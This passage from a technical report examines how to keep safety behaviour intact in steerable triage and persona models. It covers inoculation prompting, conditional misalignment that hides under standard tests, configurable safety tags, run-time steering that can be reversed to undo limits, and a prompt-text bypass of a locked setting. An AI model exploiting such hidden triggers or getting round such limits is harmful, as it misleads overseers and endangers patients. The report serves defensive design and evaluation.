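One way to protect default behavior is to include it in the training data. The developer adds examples that specify no target attributes and uses the original model's answers as the responses. This takes little work because nobody has to label the examples. It also fits the finding that models lose less safety when they train on their own answers.

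Different kinds of training examples would preserve different behaviors. Casualty cases without a target could preserve the model's ordinary triage decisions and teach it not to treat a missing target as "high" or "low". Everyday conversations could help it keep writing coherent prose after training on thousands of one-letter answers. Harmful requests paired with refusals could preserve refusals. One kind probably can't replace another, since Alpaca consists of ordinary requests and training on it still weakened refusals.

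Training on the original model's answers also preserves its faults. A developer who dislikes a default, such as GPT-4o's strong lean toward the high option, should correct those answers before training on them.

The evidence for adding refusals is encouraging but limited. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 safety examples into the Alpaca dataset, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers with the worst score fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. It was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000. Nearly all the improvement came from the first few hundred examples, and the model remained less safe than before fine-tuning.

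Research on inoculation prompting comes closer to the steerable case. In this technique, the developer adds an explicit request for an unwanted trait to the training examples that show it, then leaves the request out when people use the model. The model can then learn the trait as a response to the request instead of as general behavior. A target in the prompt might protect default behavior in the same way. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained this way rarely showed the trait by default, but some related prompts still brought it out.

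*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of including training examples whose prompts don't request an unwanted trait. In each of six experiments, nearly all the training answers combined a desired trait with an unwanted one, such as technical vocabulary with harmful financial advice. Only 5% of the examples were clean, showing the desired trait alone. The researchers repeated the clean examples until they made up a quarter of training and gave them varied prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait. The prompts for the other examples still asked for it explicitly.

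Compared with ordinary inoculation prompting, this method reduced the unwanted trait by default in all six experiments and preserved more of the desired one on average. Repetition explained only part of the benefit, since repeating the same clean examples with the request left in the prompt gave worse results. Varied prompts also suppressed the unwanted trait better on average than a single neutral one. Sorting mistakes were harmful in one direction, because examples wrongly counted as clean brought the unwanted trait back.

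A triage developer could copy this design by using cases with no target for about a quarter of the training, under many different ordinary system messages. The answers in these cases should still show competent triage, because in one experiment, clean examples that showed neither trait failed to preserve the desired one. Nobody appears to have tested the design on a model that makes decisions for a stated target, so the right proportion is unknown.

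Mixing can also hide a problem without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) combined harmful training data with harmless data and found that the models looked almost entirely safe on standard tests, but behaved badly again when the test prompts resembled the harmful data. In a triage model, the low-fairness examples are the most likely source of this hidden behavior, because they teach the model to reason from prejudice. The model might behave well in everyday conversation and still show that prejudice when given a casualty report without a target.

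If developers keep the steering in an adapter, a simpler safeguard is to have their software detach the adapter whenever a request has no target. This gives no protection when a request has a target, even a neutral one.

### A before-and-after test

To find out what training has changed, the developer runs the same questions through the original model and the trained one under four conditions.

| Condition | Compare with | What a difference would mean |
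|---|---|---|
| No target | The original model with no target | Training changed the default |
| Neutral target | The trained model with no target | The mere presence of a target changes behavior |
| Highest target | The trained model at neutral, and the original model with the same prompt | The high setting affects safety |
| Lowest target | The same two comparisons | The low setting affects safety |

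The original model should also be tested with the target prompts, because an instruction to favor deserving patients might change its refusals without any training. If the trained model's refusals change by the same amount, the instruction is more likely the cause than the training. A model trained only on prompts with targets may also behave differently with a neutral target than with none. In that case, the developer can have the software always use the safer option.

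The questions should include casualty cases, at least three sets of unsafe requests from different benchmarks, and some correct answers for the tester to challenge. The test should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would look safe. Some of the unsafe requests should resemble the training cases in subject and format. If the model learned to answer with a letter, someone should read a sample of its replies before trusting an automatic judge.

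Small benchmarks can miss a real loss of safety behavior. If harmful answers rise from 5% to 7%, a benchmark of 440 questions would show about 22 before training and 31 afterward, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 1,840 questions, the counts would be about 92 and 129, a difference that would rarely occur by chance. Repeating the whole training with several seeds is just as important, because two runs of the same recipe differed by nine points.

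The developer should also count changes in each direction. If the model now answers 40 requests it used to refuse and refuses 40 it used to answer, the overall refusal rate stays the same. The developer should still read the 40 newly answered requests, because they might all concern medicines or weapons, which users are especially likely to ask a military medic's assistant about.

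## Setting limits on what a target value can command

A model that follows every setting will also follow bad ones. In triage, a user who sets low fairness is asking for favoritism, and one who sets high affiliation focus is asking for favoritism toward the medic's own unit. Better steering makes these settings more dangerous, because the model applies them more reliably. Preserving the model's default behavior doesn't help once a user has chosen a target.

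### The legal limit on triage priorities

Article 12 of the 1949 First Geneva Convention requires each side in a war to care for the wounded soldiers in its power, including the enemy's. It prohibits discriminating against them based on sex, race, nationality, religion, political opinions or similar criteria, and allows only "urgent medical reasons" to determine who is treated first. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) likewise states that medical reasons, not nationality, justify priority.

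Suppose a medic has two patients, a soldier from the medic's own unit with a broken arm and an enemy soldier who is bleeding heavily. A model set to high affiliation focus might have the medic treat the broken arm first, which Article 12 forbids. Article 12 would also forbid this if the bleeding soldier were from another unit of the same army, because unit membership isn't a medical reason either.

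High merit focus has the same problem, since a patient's responsibility for the situation is not a medical reason. The thief and the armed robber in the earlier cases appear to be civilians in peacetime, so Article 12 doesn't cover them. But it does protect a wounded enemy soldier who has just attacked the medic's unit. Low merit focus and low affiliation focus are compatible with the rule only if "low" means ignoring merit or affiliation. If the model has learned to do the opposite of the high setting, it might favor the enemy soldier even when the medic's comrade has more urgent injuries. Article 12 allows more variation in attitudes to risk, which concern how to treat patients more than who deserves treatment.

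Some military ethicists think medics may sometimes depart from this rule. The article *Caring for Compatriots* describes a case from Iraq in which an American soldier and an allied Iraqi soldier both have gunshot wounds to the chest. There is only one chest-tube kit and enough local anesthetic for one patient. Participants in an American workshop chose the American "because he's our brother". *Caring for Compatriots* defends this choice when the injuries are equal, arguing that soldiers have special duties to their comrades and that loyalty keeps a unit effective. When a comrade's wound is slight and an enemy's life is in danger, it argues that the enemy's need should come first once the comrade is stable. In cases between these two, it gives medics more leeway and sometimes allows them to save one comrade instead of two strangers. The article concedes that varying care by nationality violates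 the Conventions on its face.

Another departure from the rule is to first treat the soldiers who can return to duty soonest. In 1942, military doctors used scarce penicillin to cure soldiers with gonorrhea before treating seriously wounded men who would never fight again. A report on military ethics from the Simons Center (2026) describes recent arguments for such "reverse triage" in future large-scale wars, when medical supplies may be very short. A commander might therefore ask for a setting that conflicts with Article 12 for reasons unrelated to prejudice.

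The In the Moment program can reply that it studies how trusted experts differ, and that measuring a medic's affiliation focus doesn't endorse it. DARPA (2023) also assigned two research organizations to bring in experts on ethical, legal and societal questions throughout the work. This is a good defense of the research, but a weaker defense of deploying the result, because the program also intends to set an AI to decide as a particular expert would, according to the slides of McVay and colleagues. If that expert favors comrades over patients with worse injuries, the measured preference becomes an instruction to the AI. According to the slides, the program is restricted to decisions with several right answers, and an unlawful choice shouldn't count as one of them.

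Hu and colleagues warned that malicious people could use methods like theirs to align models with harmful aims, and called for research on preventing this. There is little legal guidance so far. Lewis and Wiheba (2026) point out in *State Reliance on AI for Humanitarian Activities in Armed Conflict* that international discussions have focused on military uses such as weapons and targeting, and far less on whether states may rely on AI for the humanitarian work that the laws of war regulate.

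### Safer answers to harmful personas

Outside triage, a user can set values by describing a persona, and the resulting harm may be hard to anticipate. A religious conservative can argue against same-sex marriage without demeaning gay people, but a model playing that persona may demean them while making the argument. Neither the topic nor the persona is malicious, so a filter for malicious requests could miss the problem.

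*When Personas Become Harmful* (Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2026) built a dataset of such cases from debate topics and news stories. GPT-4.1 wrote a persona for each side of a question, then revised the question and the personas until GPT-4o-mini gave a harmful answer or the attempts ran out. This worked for 47% of the debate topics and 55% of the news events. Personas built around power, meaning status and dominance over others, led to harmful answers in 72% of cases, compared with 38% for personas built around universalism, or concern for all people.

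To avoid simply favoring one side of each controversy, the study based its definition of harm on the global citizenship principles of UNESCO, the United Nations' education and culture agency, which include human rights and respect for diversity. An automatic judge scored each answer for harmfulness and for faithfulness to the persona. Three people who checked 60 answers agreed with the judge 89% of the time. But they also found harm in 24% of the persona-based answers that the judge had called safe, so its scores may understate harm.

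To train safer models, the researchers had a language model rewrite the harmful answers according to the principles, then fine-tuned five open models on the rewrites. Both scores run from 0 to 1. In the table, "trained" means that the model was given supervised fine-tuning and tested with the persona in the prompt.

| Model | Harm: no persona | Harm: persona | Harm: trained | Faithfulness: no persona | Faithfulness: persona | Faithfulness: trained |
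|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.113 | 0.619 | 0.369 | 0.401 | 0.809 | 0.728 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.078 | 0.647 | 0.394 | 0.359 | 0.816 | 0.769 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.051 | 0.574 | 0.251 | 0.142 | 0.789 | 0.671 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.035 | 0.420 | 0.268 | 0.159 | 0.639 | 0.649 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.026 | 0.616 | 0.245 | 0.176 | 0.842 | 0.635 |

Training cut harmfulness by 0.152 to 0.371. The original models were much safer without a persona, but only because they weren't expressing one. Faithfulness stayed above 0.63 after training, though it fell by 0.05 to 0.21 in four of the five models and rose slightly in Qwen3 8B. Some of that loss is desirable. For example, one persona in the dataset believes that any hesitation to crush urban disorder is treason, and a model can't fully express that view without causing harm.

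Adding direct preference optimization made the Llama and Qwen models safer still, but even less faithful. Llama's harmfulness fell from 0.251 to 0.176 and its faithfulness from 0.671 to 0.561. Even the safest trained model was far more harmful with a persona than without one, so training on better answers reduces harmfulness but doesn't set a firm limit on it.

### Making safety itself adjustable

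Another approach makes safety a separate setting. Configurable Safety Tuning, a 2024 method by Víctor Gallego, trained a model with two kinds of system prompt, one asking for safe answers and one allowing uncensored ones. It used reversed pairs, in which the preferred answer changed with the prompt. Controllable Safety Alignment, from the same year, instead used a written description of what the model may produce, which authorized users could edit without retraining the model. For example, a game studio might allow violent scenes that a school would not.

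Shen and colleagues' second model extends this idea to two settings, safety and adherence to the persona, each with levels from 1 to 5. The researchers trained it on three kinds of answers. Answers written without the persona served as examples of high safety and low adherence, the original persona-based answers as examples of low safety and high adherence, and the rewritten answers as examples of fairly high levels of both. The table shows how Qwen3 14B responded when the researchers asked for maximum adherence and changed only the safety setting.

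| Safety setting | Measured safety | Measured adherence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.360 | 0.955 |
| 2 | 0.458 | 0.949 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.881 |
| 4 | 0.686 | 0.805 |
| 5 | 0.797 | 0.675 |

The safety setting clearly works for this model, but measured safety also depends on the adherence setting. With safety fixed at 5, raising adherence from 1 to 5 lowered measured safety from 0.986 to 0.797. A developer who locks safety at its maximum therefore can't assume that answers will be equally safe at every adherence setting. For Llama 3.1 8B, the safety setting barely worked. Averaged over the adherence settings, measured safety rose only from 0.76 to 0.80 across the safety setting's whole range.

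The model also behaved oddly at combinations of target values that were rare in training. When the researchers set both safety and adherence to 1, Qwen3 14B still scored 0.796 on adherence, probably because only three training examples had that combination.

Shen and colleagues argue that offering a low-safety setting adds little risk, because the original model already gives unsafe answers to the same personas. Their figures support this for some models but not for Qwen3 8B. At maximum adherence and minimum safety, the fine-tuned model scored 0.406 on safety. If safety is one minus harmfulness, its harmfulness was about 0.59, compared with 0.42 for the original model with a persona. The training examples for that setting were mostly harmful answers, whereas the original model gives harmful answers only some of the time. Training could therefore have made the model give them more consistently.

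Their other argument is more convincing. An explicit safety tag is easier to audit than a long prompt that gradually leads a model to produce something harmful. The company or agency running the model can also set the tag itself and keep users from changing it.

### Adjusting an agent's choices at run time

A developer can instead leave the model unchanged and adjust the probabilities of its choices. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Kitware tested this on agents trained by reinforcement learning to score points in text-based adventure games. These agents choose between described actions, as a triage assistant does, though they are not language models that write answers.

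For each attribute, such as killing or deception, the researchers trained a classifier to predict whether an action involves it. The classifiers averaged 89% accuracy and missed about one in ten of the actions they were supposed to catch. While the agent plays, the software combines two sets of probabilities:

π(*a*) = (1 − α)*P*<sub>agent</sub>(*a*) + α*P*<sub>attribute</sub>(*a*)

Here *P*<sub>agent</sub> comes from the agent, *P*<sub>attribute</sub> comes from the classifier and favors actions without the unwanted attribute, and α is the classifier's weight. In one scene, the agent stands over a wounded man and can either break his neck or take his supplies and leave him alive. If the agent gives killing a probability of 0.8 and the classifier gives it 0.1, setting α to 0.5 lowers the probability of killing to 0.45. Even with α at 1, the probability is 0.1, so this method can make an action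 less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The researchers compared the result with an "artificial conscience", an earlier method that penalizes harmful actions during training. The table gives points as a percentage of those available, and the other columns are scaled so that an agent choosing at random scores 100. Each figure for killing or deception comes from steering against that attribute. The figures for all violations are averages over agents that were each steered against a single attribute.

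| Agent | Points | All violations | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 | 162 | 142 |
| Classifier weight 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 101 | 79 |
| Classifier weight 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 50 | 65 |
| Artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 102 | 98 |
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At a weight of 0.5, steering removed more than a third of all violations, but the agent lost nearly half its points. With the artificial conscience, violations fell by almost as much and the agent kept 93% of its points. Run-time steering did better on the attribute it targeted. A weight of 1 cut killing to less than a third of its original level, but at that weight the agent scored no better than chance. The main advantage of run-time steering is that a developer can change the weight or the attribute without retraining the agent.

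Reducing one kind of harm can also increase another. Deception and spying tended to rise as killing and physical harm fell, probably because lying is often the alternative to violence in the games. Similarly, a classifier that stops a triage model from choosing patients by unit membership might leave it free to favor those who speak the medic's language. The developer would have to test for such substitutions.

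The paper also tests the method in reverse, steering agents trained with the artificial conscience toward violations. Deception, killing and intended harm rose almost to the levels seen in agents without that training. The paper presents this as useful when the original training instilled the wrong values, but it also lets anyone who controls the classifier undo a limit built into the agent.

### Comparing the possible limits

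The limits differ mainly in which legitimate choices they take away from users.

| Limit | How it works | Cost in steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower range | Users can't select extreme levels | Users lose the extremes but keep most of the middle |
| Fixed rule above the setting | Medical urgency decides first, and the target only breaks ties | The setting has no effect when urgency differs |
| Refusals at the extremes | Training pairs extreme targets with refusals | Nearby levels may trigger refusals too |
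| Check outside the model | Separate software blocks or discourages some choices | Mistakes by the check override legitimate settings |
| Restricted authority | Only certain people can change the setting | Everyone else has a fixed model |

Shen and colleagues tested a narrower range by training another version of Qwen3 8B without the low-safety answers. Adherence dropped almost exclusively for users who wanted the extreme settings. At maximum adherence and minimum safety, it fell from 0.939 to 0.775, while measured safety rose from 0.406 to 0.689. With both settings at 3, adherence fell only from 0.683 to 0.672, and safety stayed at 0.75.

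That result makes a narrower range attractive for attributes such as risk aversion, where moderate levels are useful and the extremes are reckless or paralyzing. The developer should base the range on measured behavior, not on the number users see. A model that overshoots may behave almost the same at 0.6 as at 1, so a cap of 0.6 would achieve little. A narrower range doesn't solve the problem with Article 12, because even a mild preference for comrades can decide a case in which the injuries differ slightly.

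A fixed rule suits that problem better. The software first groups patients by urgency, and the model applies the target only to patients in the same group. If the thief has worse injuries than the person who tried to stop the theft, the thief comes first under every target. However, the rule greatly reduces what users can control. If patients fall evenly into four urgency groups, the target applies to only 25% of randomly chosen pairs of patients, and with ten groups it applies to only 10%.

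For such a rule to work, the urgency rating has to come from a step that doesn't receive the target, since a model told to favor comrades might rate their injuries as more urgent. The developer also has to decide what may break a tie in urgency. *Caring for Compatriots* would allow loyalty to break it, but Article 12, read literally, would not, because loyalty isn't a medical reason. Treating whoever arrived first avoids the dispute, but the affiliation setting then has no effect.

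Developers can also teach the model this rule with training cases in which the more urgent patient is the right answer at every target value. This works for free-text advice, where software can't easily sort the options first. But unlike software, which applies the rule every time, the model may not apply it to unfamiliar cases.

Refusal examples are easy to add, but a triage model trained on them may learn to refuse a particular tag and still obey the same request in other words. A refusal can also leave a medic without advice in an emergency. It would be better to train the model to decide by urgency and say that it has disregarded the setting. Training examples do not guarantee this behavior, however. When Qi and colleagues added refusals to ordinary fine-tuning data, the refusals only partly reduced harmful answers.

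A check outside the model can be simpler than Kitware's classifiers. For affiliation, the software can run each case twice, swapping the patients' units the second time. If the recommended patient changes, unit membership influenced the decision and the software can withhold the recommendation. This check needs no labeled data, but it doubles the number of model calls. Applying it to every case would make the affiliation setting useless, but applying it only when urgency differs would preserve the setting for ties. The check won't detect favoritism based on language or appearance unless it swaps those details too.

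Restricting who can change the target value keeps the full range available to authorized people. A hospital's medical director might choose the risk setting, for example, while individual medics could see it but not change it. This prevents casual misuse, and a log of changes shows who is responsible for each one. It also reduces flexibility in the field, where a medic may have good reason to depart from a setting chosen days earlier. The restriction fails if the authorized person wants something unlawful, as when a commander orders reverse triage, so it can't replace a fixed rule.

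The restriction also has to cover every way a value can reach the model. If the target is text in the prompt, someone could bypass the locked setting by writing "our own people come first" in the casualty report. Researchers who study how medics differ still need the full range of settings, including ones that no hospital or army should use. They can keep the full range in a separate research version with controlled access, as Shen and colleagues plan to do with their model, and leave those settings out of the version for medics.
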